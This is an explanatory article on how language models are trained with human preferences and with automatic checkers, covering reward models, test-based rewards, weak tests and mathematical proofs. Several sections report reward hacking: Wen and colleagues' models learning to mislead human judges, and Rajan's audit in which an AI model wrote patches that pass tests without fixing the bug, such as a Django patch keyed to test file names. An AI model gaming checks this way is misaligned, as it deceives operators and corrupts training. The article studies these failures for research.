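# Verifiable feedback: why AI training works differently for code and system administration than for creative and strategic work

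## How models learn from feedback

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system tries something, receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and usually to imitate good answers. The model being trained, seen as a rule for producing outputs, is called the *policy*.

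The source of the reward depends on the task. A computer can test a program by running it, but the reward for a short story depends on whether a reader likes it. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and luck affects the outcome. So the *operator*, the person who gives an AI system a task and then accepts, rejects or rates the result, is one of several judges for some tasks and the only judge for others.

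### A single training step

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) divides reinforcement learning into sampling, scoring and adjusting. The model produces several attempts at a prompt, and each attempt gets a reward. Training then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely next time.

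*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, gives the sizes for a real run. Each step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, so 512 scored attempts. What counted was how an attempt did against the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps on a model called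 R1-Zero, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, because a model trained on reward alone can lose its fluency.

No one has to show the model a right answer in this loop, but the reward only sorts attempts the model already makes, which limits what it can teach. Clay and colleagues gave a reward only when the output contained one exact film quotation. A model that produced the line in about 3.5% of attempts before training learned to produce it reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The models differed in size as well as starting rate, but the pattern held when the researchers first trained the line into a model or out of it. They also found that a reward that gives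 accurate partial credit for near misses can teach a behaviour the model almost never showed before.

### Reward from people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took its modern form with Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. Having a person score every attempt would have cost far too much, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. So they trained a second network to stand in for the person. The loop runs like this:

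1. The policy acts, and the software picks out pairs of short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip, or marks the two as equal or impossible to compare.
3. The second network, the *reward model*, adjusts its scores until they predict the person's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, while new comparisons keep coming in.

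The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians have used since the 1950s. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Only the gap matters. A person who picks the better of two wrong answers produces the same kind of data as a person who picks the better of two right ones, so the comparisons don't show the point at which an output becomes correct.

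Each comparison took a person only three to five seconds, and the backflip needed only about an hour of human time. People saw less than 1% of what the policy did. For the rest, the reward was a prediction of what a person would have preferred. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, because otherwise the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

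With language models, people compare written answers instead of clips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual order of steps. Developers train the model to imitate good demonstrations, collect choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and fit the reward model to those choices. They then optimise the policy against the reward model, gather new failures, and repeat the process.

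### Reward from a checker

For some tasks, a program can score the model's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this program is called a *checker*, and its verdict on each output is the reward. For mathematics, it might extract the final number and compare it with the known answer. For code, it runs tests. RLVR uses the same optimisation as RLHF and differs only in where the reward comes from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, distinguishes the two methods by whether a program or another neural network judges the output.

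The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a family of open models trained at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert recalls in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the team first meant to call it reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. "Verifiable" covers more tasks. A sum has one right answer to compare against, but a programmer can write the same function correctly in countless ways, and a checker can accept any of them without a list of correct answers.

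The early gains were modest. After preference training, the team applied RLVR using about 30,000 prompts, which covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. Their smaller model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school problems. It stayed at 83.9% on one of two coding tests and rose from 78.6% to 79.2% on the other. Training got noisier when they added a reward model's scores to the checker's results. The large demonstration came with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek scored mathematics and code with fixed rules. It didn't use reward models for those tasks because it had seen *reward hacking* in large runs, where the policy raises the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

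### How developers combine the two in 2026

R1-Zero, trained only on checkable problems, did poorly at writing and open questions. DeepSeek therefore gave R1 a later training stage of 1,700 steps that used both checkable and preference rewards. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because training on them for longer risked reward hacking.

Developers now commonly choose rewards by task. *InfiX-V1* (2026) runs code against tests in a sealed environment, checks mathematical answers for equivalence, and trains separate specialist models, then merges them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run without RLHF, because every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check. *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with an RLHF stage for open-ended quality, which has no such check.

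A *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an open-ended result, falls between the two. A judge, normally another language model, marks each criterion, and the marks add up to a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where correctness is not binary, but one that depends heavily on the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the conventional reward model with rubrics and a judging model for tasks that are hard to verify, and kept tests and simple rules for those that are easy to verify. A rubric is more explicit than a preference, but a neural network still decides whether the output meets it.

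Some developers combine sources of feedback within a single task. For agents that use tools, *InfiX-V1* multiplies the test reward by two rubric scores between 0 and 1, one for the solution and one for the agent's behaviour. An agent with a full test reward of 1 and rubric scores of 0.5 and 0.8 gets 0.4. An agent gets zero if its test reward is zero, whatever scores the judge gives it, or if it is caught reward hacking. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also combines rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks into one number.

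Labels such as "RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) are now used more loosely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, groups chat and safety with software and mathematics in one large "RLVR" stage. NVIDIA and DeepSeek both then train more than ten specialist models and merge them by *distillation*, in which a single model makes its own attempts and shifts its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. An operator therefore uses one model whose parameters hold habits learned from both tests and preferences.

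The preferences in "human feedback" now also often come from a model imitating human opinion. R1's helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged, and *Rufus-Air* used a ready-made reward model and collected no new human labels. People still do some of this work. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists choosing between outputs among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

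### Correctness, judged correctness and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused. *Correctness* is whether the result does what the task required. *Judged correctness* is whether a particular person thinks it does, usually after limited time to decide. The *training reward* is the number the optimiser receives.

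A small function is enough to distinguish all three. Suppose an operator asks for code that reads day-first dates from British invoices and raises an error if the date does not exist. The training reward is 1 if the code passes two tests: "25/12/2025" must give the text "2025-12-25", and "31/01/2024" must give "2024-01-31". The model makes three attempts.

| Attempt | Correct? | Operator's judgement | Training reward |
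|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the month first where it can, otherwise the day | No | Right | 1 |
| Reads the day first, returns text | Yes | Wrong | 1 |
| Reads the day first, returns a date object | Yes | Right | 0 |

The month-first function passes both tests because 25 and 31 cannot be months. The operator tries "14/07/2025", sees the right date and approves. An invoice dated 03/04/2025 will come out as 4 March instead of 3 April, with no error message. The next function is correct, but the operator types "29/02/2023", gets an error and takes it for a bug, forgetting that 2023 was not a leap year. The last function is also correct, and its answer looks like the expected text on the operator's screen, but it fails the tests because it returns a date object and the tests compare that with text.

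For this group of three, DeepSeek's formula converts those rewards into advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Training therefore makes the month-first function more likely and pushes hardest against a function that works. A reward model that accurately predicted this operator's preferences would also favour the month-first function and would mark down the other correct one, so the only function that both sources of reward encourage is the wrong one.

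Wen and colleagues deliberately created almost this situation. In their programming task, a correct program had to pass every test for a problem, 34 on average. The human judges were students with ten minutes per program, and in a pilot study such judges wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests. That reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. Training on it raised approval with hardly any gain in correctness.

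### Corrections, edits and complaints

So far the operator has only said yes or no, or picked one of two options, but people also give richer feedback. A thumbs down on the month-first function shows that something is wrong somewhere in the code. A complaint that "03/04/2025 came out as 4 March" gives an input, the wrong output and, by implication, the right one, which is enough to write a new test. An edit to the code gives a whole replacement, which developers can use as an example for the model to imitate or as the preferred version in a comparison with the original.

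*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes this at industrial scale. DeepSeek collects negative feedback and failure cases from its employees, rebuilds the tools and conditions of each failure, and trains the model on the reconstructed cases. For coding, software agents turn difficult work sessions into tasks with automatic checks. A separate agent inspects each task for factual errors and for checks that do not match the task description. This inspection is needed because complaints can be mistaken. For example, the operator who disliked the error for 29 February 2023, a date that does not exist, would have contributed a test that fails correct code.

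A complaint about a date can be turned into a check because the date is either right or wrong. An editor who rewrites the last page of a story also gives far more information than a star rating would, but the rewrite reflects the editor's taste, and another good editor might restore the original. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, calls writing "extremely unverifiable".

Code and prose don't divide neatly into correctness and opinion, though. In the date example, the two tests matched correctness on one function out of three, and so did the operator. The advantage of the tests is that somebody can add "03/04/2025" to them once, and every later attempt will be checked against it.

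## What makes an outcome checkable

The word "checkable" covers several properties, and a task can have some of them without the others. A test suite has several advantages over an operator's opinion: it runs in seconds, takes almost no resources to rerun, and gives the same result whoever runs it on the same code. Whether a diet is good for people is also a question of fact, but finding out takes years. Clicks arrive instantly and in huge numbers, but they record only approval. For example, the coding tool Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit. According to Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, its model learns from which edits people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day.

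### Wei's five properties

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and splits verifiability into five properties:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
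- **Low noise:** the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank solutions from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

The two tests for the invoice-date function do well on truth, speed and scale. They are noisy, though, because they passed the month-first function and failed a function that works. They also give no partial credit.

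Partial credit can decide whether a model learns anything. One example is the task of finding two secret prime numbers of 1,000 digits each, given only their product. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an answer can be checked in a split second but is practically impossible to find. The task has an objectively correct answer, and many guesses can be checked quickly and without noise. But a wrong guess gives no useful sign of how close it was, so a model can't learn from it. By contrast, one problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Each arrangement can be scored by the size of the outer hexagon, so a slightly smaller one earns a slightly better score. Wei counts this problem as having all five properties and predicts that AI will solve every solvable problem of that kind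 within a few years.

The law is still a conjecture, though a well-motivated one. A model improves through small adjustments, so it learns most when it can make many of them and each is based on a lot of accurate information. The evidence for the law is less clear. Wei notes that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to check, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

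### Practice needs repetition

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes checkability as how far an AI can "practice" something (quoted in Willison, 2025). The environment must be *resettable* (the model can start a new attempt), *efficient* (it can make many attempts), and *rewardable* (an automated process can score each attempt).

Only rewardability concerns how an attempt is judged. Wei's list covers whether a checker can handle many solutions, but not whether anyone can produce many solutions from the same starting point. An election result, for example, takes only a moment to look up, but nobody can rerun the campaign.

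Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, used this gap to explain why AI systems were then improving more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary websites and apps) than at coding or mathematics. Success at computer use is easy to check. For example, an order has either been placed or not. Patel argues, however, that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can make many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. For a coding task, a developer can copy the software into a thousand identical sealed environments and put an agent in each. But a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon's live site, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

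Developers can build replicas of Gmail or Slack for agents to practise on, but this took a lot of manual work when Patel was writing. Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once coding models could build the replicas. Patel also mentions two other causes of the slow progress. Early training includes much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, the word-sized pieces into which a model's input is divided. Patel doesn't separate the effects of these causes, so repetition is a plausible explanation that the essay leaves untested.

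This applies even more to tasks that no one can repeat, such as building a business or winning a court case. The result may take months or years, and no one can replay the events thousands of times with small changes to find out which action made the difference. DeepSeek's training formula would have nothing to compare a single attempt with, so the model would learn nothing from it.

Checkable outcomes matter so much because current models need many attempts to learn a task. People can learn to run a business by running one or two. A model that could learn from so little experience would depend much less on repetition, which is why Patel thinks learning on the job will be the next big advance.

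### Zhao's five levels of feedback

*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhimin Zhao, 2026) ranks tasks by the quality of the feedback a learner gets. It argues that a task's rank predicts the benefit of more computing power better than any property of the model does.

| Level | Feedback | What the learner can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Right and wrong answers look identical | A measure so thoroughly gamed that real improvement and gaming produce the same figures |
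| 1 | Adversarial | The target moves in response to learning | A search ranking that websites try to game |
| 2 | Noisy | Each observation is unreliable, but enough of them settle the question | Spam detection |
| 3 | Indirect | Wrong answers eventually fail, but nothing confirms a right one | Testing a program |
| 4 | Direct | Every answer gets an immediate and certain verdict | Checking a formal proof |

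Learning from noisy outcomes is possible but takes more data. For example, it takes thousands of flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one that lands heads 51% of the time.

The month-first date function fits Level 3 well. It is wrong on 132 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, which are all the dates whose day is 12 or lower, except those like 5 May where the day and month match. Two dates picked at random would both miss the bug about 41% of the time, and ten would miss it about 1% of the time. Each passed test adds a little evidence that a function is correct, but no number of random tests proves it. Someone with a trusted calendar could test this function on all 73,049 dates from 1900 to 2099 in about a second, but most programs accept far too many possible inputs to test them all.

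Zhao lists program testing at Level 3 but later counts test suites among the sources of Level 4 feedback for code. Both can be right, depending on what is being checked. Running the tests shows with certainty, within moments, whether a function passes them, but it doesn't establish that the function is correct.

A single ranking puts all noisy feedback on one level, whether each observation takes a second or ten years. It also doesn't capture tasks that belong to several levels at once. For example, a company entering a new market faces both luck (Level 2) and rivals who react to what it does (Level 1).

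### Is checking easier than producing?

Checkers are useful in training largely because, for many tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than producing one. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though a layperson can soon tell whether it works. Computer scientists formalize this idea with *NP*, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

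But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. At most it shows that solving can be hard where checking is easy. For some problems, checking is harder than solving. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since it can just print a word and end, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wei also acknowledges several everyday cases where checking is no easier than solving. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them.

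Someone who delegates programming work has to judge only the program they receive, not every conceivable program, and they can send it back if they can't tell whether it stops. This makes Turing's result less of an obstacle for them than it seems. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high can ask for a taller one if the pile they get is so close to six inches that only a precision instrument could settle the matter.

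The operator can also make work easier to check by asking for evidence along with it. For example, someone who receives only the product of two large primes has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can check this quickly if the factors are included.

This reply works only if the operator notices that they can't tell, and the operator who approved the month-first function had no doubts. Security has the same difficulty. Someone can check whether a particular line lets an attacker in by trying the attack, but confirming that no line does means ruling out attacks for every possible input. A reviewer can find flaws one at a time for the programmer to fix, but the process ends when the reviewer finds no more, even though some may remain.

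Much depends on how often a serious flaw stays hard to recognise after someone points it out. If that is rare, operators can have other people or AI systems look for flaws and only need to confirm what they find. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and their tricks tend to be easy to follow once explained. This is some evidence that serious flaws rarely stay hard to recognise once pointed out, but it is weak because nobody can count the tricks that went unnoticed.

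Delegation doesn't always need certainty. Auditing, for example, is worth doing even though it catches only some fraud. A check's errors matter more in training, because the policy may make millions of attempts, and if a type of wrong answer reliably passes the check, training makes it more common.

### Preparing the check in advance

People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand, once per problem instead of once per attempt. Marking a competition mathematics problem may mean solving it, but a marker with an answer key only has to compare two answers. Reading code for mistakes is slow, but a good set of tests quickly checks any program written for the problem. Wei notes that the programming-exercise site Leetcode marks its users' solutions this way.

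Automatic checking saves a lot of human time over a training run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If a person needed one minute to mark each attempt, the marking would take nearly 89,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

Some prepared checks are reliable in only one direction. Wei gives the example of asking for the name of a Dutch footballer. A list of famous Dutch players confirms any name on it, but a name missing from it might still belong to a real Dutch player. Marking by the list alone would therefore produce *false negatives*, correct results that the checker rejects. Program tests more often have the opposite weakness. If the tests are right, a failure proves that the program is wrong, but a pass may be a *false positive*, a wrong result that the checker accepts. For some tasks, nobody can prepare an answer key at all. Short stories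 are an example, because good ones have too little in common.

### Correct by the specification, but not what was wanted

An answer key or test suite can't be better than the *specification*, the statement of what a correct result must do. Suppose the invoices in the date example include a few from an American supplier who writes the month first. A function that reads every date day-first meets the specification but gets those invoices wrong. More tests written from the same specification wouldn't catch the mistake, so someone has to notice that the request didn't account for month-first dates.

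In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) thinks that outsiders who bring questions to mathematicians are unlikely to ask the one whose answer would help them most, and that working out the better question often takes close collaboration.

Mathematical results can be checked about as well as any results can, which makes mathematics the hardest case for anyone who equates checkable with valuable. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a computer verifies every step of a proof, and Zhao uses Lean as a model of Level 4 feedback. *Math 2.0*, the slides for a talk by Terence Tao (2026), lists further advantages: mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, checking one requires no physical experiment, and a huge literature is available digitally. Tao credits this combination for AI's rapid progress at solving mathematical problems.

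That progress includes some of the most famous problems in the field. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". OpenAI's proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, released a proof for a fluid with no such force. Lean can check a proof of either statement, but not which statement answers the question that people cared about. A proof can also be certain before people have absorbed it, and *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed the new results in order of how "digested" each one was.

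Three days after OpenAI's September announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms the field. Joseph Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026) reported that the signatories included Tao, who was not a long-standing sceptic and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before.

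Cohn says that even correct AI proofs are often unsatisfactory because they are full of elaborate calculation and needless complication, with little explanation of why anyone would take each step. Such a proof may contain new and important ideas, but extracting them can be long and unpleasant work. Until someone does that work, other mathematicians learn little beyond the fact that the result is true.

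According to Tao's slides, solved problems were a largely accurate proxy for understanding while proofs were scarce, but stopped being accurate when proofs became abundant. A person who solved a famous problem usually had to find a new idea first, and could then teach it to others, so counting solutions was a fair way to count ideas. A model can now produce a solution without anyone learning the idea, so the count can rise while understanding stays the same. The proof checker still works as well as before, but a correct proof is now weaker evidence that someone has learned a new idea.

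In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) shares much of the medallists' concern. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that made later lessons much easier to understand. Still, he refused to rank understanding above solving problems. Some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and Gowers thinks the field has benefited from having both. In Wei's terms, there is an objective answer to whether a proof is valid but not to how much it is worth.

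Two other critics replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, and could do the same with machine-checked ones. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point but says the misaligned measure predates AI, because universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.

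These objections concern the proofs' value and don't depend on the proofs being wrong. Evidence about that value will come slowly. The declaration describes how a major result traditionally goes through years of talks and simplification until, ideally, a textbook presents it to students. Whether an AI-found proof gets that far depends on many people's interest and effort, so feedback on its value is more like feedback on a novel than on a program.

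### Four tasks compared

Most practical tasks also have some parts that a computer can check and some that it can't. A computer can compare every output of the date-parsing function with a calendar, but it can't tell whether the operator was right to ask for day-first dates. Whether the next programmer will find the code easy to change is partly a matter of judgement.

When a web server stops working because its disk is full, only part of the repair is easy to check. If an agent deletes some old log files, an automated request can confirm that the server is answering again, but not whether someone needed those files or whether the disk will fill up again next month.

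A program can count the words in a short story and detect a forbidden phrase. A careful reader can confirm that a character's eyes are blue on one page and brown on another, but none of these checks shows whether the story is good.

A bakery chain's plan to open its first shops abroad contains sums that a spreadsheet can check and claims about import duties that someone can look up. Whether the chain should expand abroad at all is harder to check. Even a profit three years later wouldn't fully show that the decision was right, because a rival's bankruptcy might have contributed to it.

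The table rates each task on its main aim: a function that works, a server that stays up, a story worth reading or a successful launch. "Coverage" is the share of what matters that the available checks can measure.

| | Date-parsing function | Web server with a full disk | Short story | Market-entry plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objectivity** | High, once the date format is settled | High for whether it responds, lower for what was safe to delete | Low: good readers disagree | Mixed: profit is a number, but the goal and deadline are choices |
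| **Delay** | Seconds | Seconds for the repair, weeks for a recurrence | Minutes for one reader's opinion, years for a lasting reputation | Usually years |
| **Coverage** | Can be nearly complete | Partial: misses lost files and future failures | Small: length, format, consistency | Small: arithmetic and cited facts |
| **Repeatability** | Practically unlimited | High on a copy of the server, low on the live one | Unlimited drafts, limited readers | Almost none: one launch in one set of conditions |
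| **Can success be traced to the work?** | Yes | Mostly, unless traffic also fell | Partly: a reader's mood and taste matter too | Weakly: luck, rivals and execution all contribute |

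## Software: what tests establish and what they miss

Programming gives a learner more detailed feedback than almost any other work. Zhimin Zhao attributes this partly to strict syntax. A reader can still understand a sentence with a dangling modifier, but a program with a missing bracket usually won't run, so every working program in the training data is a clear example of the language's rules. Errors in code are also local. A type error message gives the line and the mismatch, such as text in place of a number. No tool can similarly locate the paragraph where an essay's argument goes wrong.

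Pieces of code can also be combined predictably. A sorting function behaves the same way in a web server as in a data pipeline, so what a model learns from one project is useful in the next. According to Zhao, this holds only if the function has no side effects and does not depend on data that other parts of the program can change. Code in large programs often does not meet these conditions.

An agent can use this feedback while it works by running the compiler, reading the message and correcting the line. The reward in reinforcement learning usually contains much less information, only a single pass or fail. Zhao describes it as a filter rather than a teacher.

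Zhao also argues that code leaves little room for superficial learning. An image classifier can score well by relying on a photograph's background instead of the object in it, but a compiler rejects code that merely resembles valid code. This is a good argument about whether a program is valid, but a much weaker one about whether it is correct, because plenty of wrong programs compile.

### From the compiler to production

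Suppose an operator asks for a function that finds the median of a list of prices. The median is the middle price once the prices are in order, or the average of the two middle prices if there is an even number of them. The model writes this in Python:

```python
def median(prices: list[float]) -> float:
    n = len(prices)
    middle = n // 2
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return prices[middle]
    return (prices[middle - 1] + prices[middle]) / 2
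```

The operator has three tests for the function, which should return the median price: [5] must give 5, [1, 2, 3] must give 2, and [10, 20, 30, 40] must give 25. The function passes all three, but it never sorts the prices, so it returns 10 instead of 20 for [30, 10, 20]. The tests missed the bug because every list was already sorted.

Software teams normally check code in several layers, and this function gets through most of them:

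| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | The median function |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compiler or parser** | The text is a valid program | What the program does | Passes |
| **Type checker** | Values are of the declared kind, normally for every input | Whether the values are right | Passes: numbers go in and a number comes out |
| **Unit tests** | The answers are right for the tested inputs | All other inputs | Passes all three |
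| **Hidden tests** | The answers are right for inputs the model could not tailor its code to | Inputs that the hidden tests also omit | Probably fails, if any list is out of order |
| **Review** | A knowledgeable person found no fault and accepts the design | Faults the reviewer overlooked | Depends on someone noticing a missing line |
| **Production** | The program has coped with real use so far | Rare inputs, and wrong answers that nobody notices | Returns wrong medians with no error message |

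The compiler and the type checker can check narrow properties for every input, while tests check the behaviour the operator cares about, but on only a few chosen inputs. The variety of those inputs matters more than their number. A thousand more lists in ascending order wouldn't expose the missing sort, but one list of five different prices in random order would have a four in five chance of exposing it, because the median price would already be in the middle one time in five.

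The function also crashes if the list is empty. The operator's request doesn't specify what should happen then, so a test for that case would only check the code against somebody's guess.

### Training on weak tests

Like the month-first date function, the faulty median function would earn the same reward in training as a correct one. It would pass the same tests every time, so the error wouldn't average out over a long run as random marking mistakes would.

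Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the damage from weak tests in a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and decision rules recorded before the data existed. The experiment used 250 short Python exercises and a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. One arm rewarded programs that passed the exercises' original tests, about 3 per exercise. The other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. The arms were otherwise the same, each with five training runs of 400 steps and groups of eight attempts at an exercise. Zhang then gave the trained models from both arms 292 exercises that they had not trained on, and scored all the resulting programs with the larger kind of test set.

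The models trained on the larger test sets did only 0.20 percentage points better. Zhang had decided beforehand that a loss of less than 1.5 points from using the smaller sets would be acceptable, and the loss was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

This was true even though some of the original tests were weak. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the model and looked for programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This flagged 77 of the 250 exercises as having weak tests. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts on those exercises failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

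Some of those attempts were correct and failed only because the extra tests had faults of their own. One exercise is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a piece of text. The reference solution that generated its extra tests had a bug, so the expected answers are wrong in 48 of the 102 tests. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, when it should be 1. Another exercise has a test on empty text, although its instructions don't define an answer for that case.

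Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 rewarded attempts that had failed the extra tests. An estimated 47.6% of them had real bugs (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang attributed more of the failures to the tests themselves. Treating every failure as a real bug would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

One reason the misplaced reward did so little harm is that correct and wrong programs that pass in the same group get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. The worst case is a group in which every passing program is wrong, because training then reinforces only wrong programs. That happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, but the share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. On the exercise where wrong programs passed most persistently,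 all 55 programs with real bugs were different from one another, so there was no single trick to reinforce. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The original tests also still passed correct programs at a higher rate than wrong ones, so the reward favoured correct work overall.

Models trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but made no matching gain on new exercises. A developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the models.

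Zhang repeated the experiment on two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta. Real bugs made up 45% of the audited false passes for DeepSeek's model and 63% for Meta's, and the average loss again stayed within the margin. Longer runs of 800 steps on both models showed no growth in the problem either, although the test on Meta's model could have missed a modest rise.

The result has a narrow scope, since the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main runs lasted 400 steps, and the exercises needed only short functions. Training raised scores on the new exercises by only about two points on average in each arm. The data can't rule out a 0.75-point loss, which would be more than a third of that gain. On 47 new exercises whose original tests were weak, the models trained with weak tests scored 1.60 points lower, but this may be chance, because the DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern.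 The experiment is good evidence that a few weak tests needn't ruin a short training run, but poor evidence about a large model that spends hours on a task and can inspect the tests.

### Audits of tests for real software

Tests for real software have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a report of a problem and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

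In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked an AI model to write patches that would pass those tests without solving the problem. Zhang cites the first version, from June 2026, as finding that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Rajan's November 2026 revision lowers the main figure from 28.6% to 22.4% of 49 tasks, because on three tasks the supposed cheat was the correct fix. In a second collection, made for training, the tests for 2 to 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch.

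The rate depends heavily on which model is the attacker. The 22.4% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks. Both could see part of the reference fix, the patch that the project had adopted. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%.

Rajan counted a patch as a cheat if it behaved differently from the reference fix on any input tried, but a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid solution. If only differences on inputs described in the problem report count, the rate is 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. Some patches were clearly cheats. One patch for the web framework Django applied its security settings only when the file names exactly matched those in the test.

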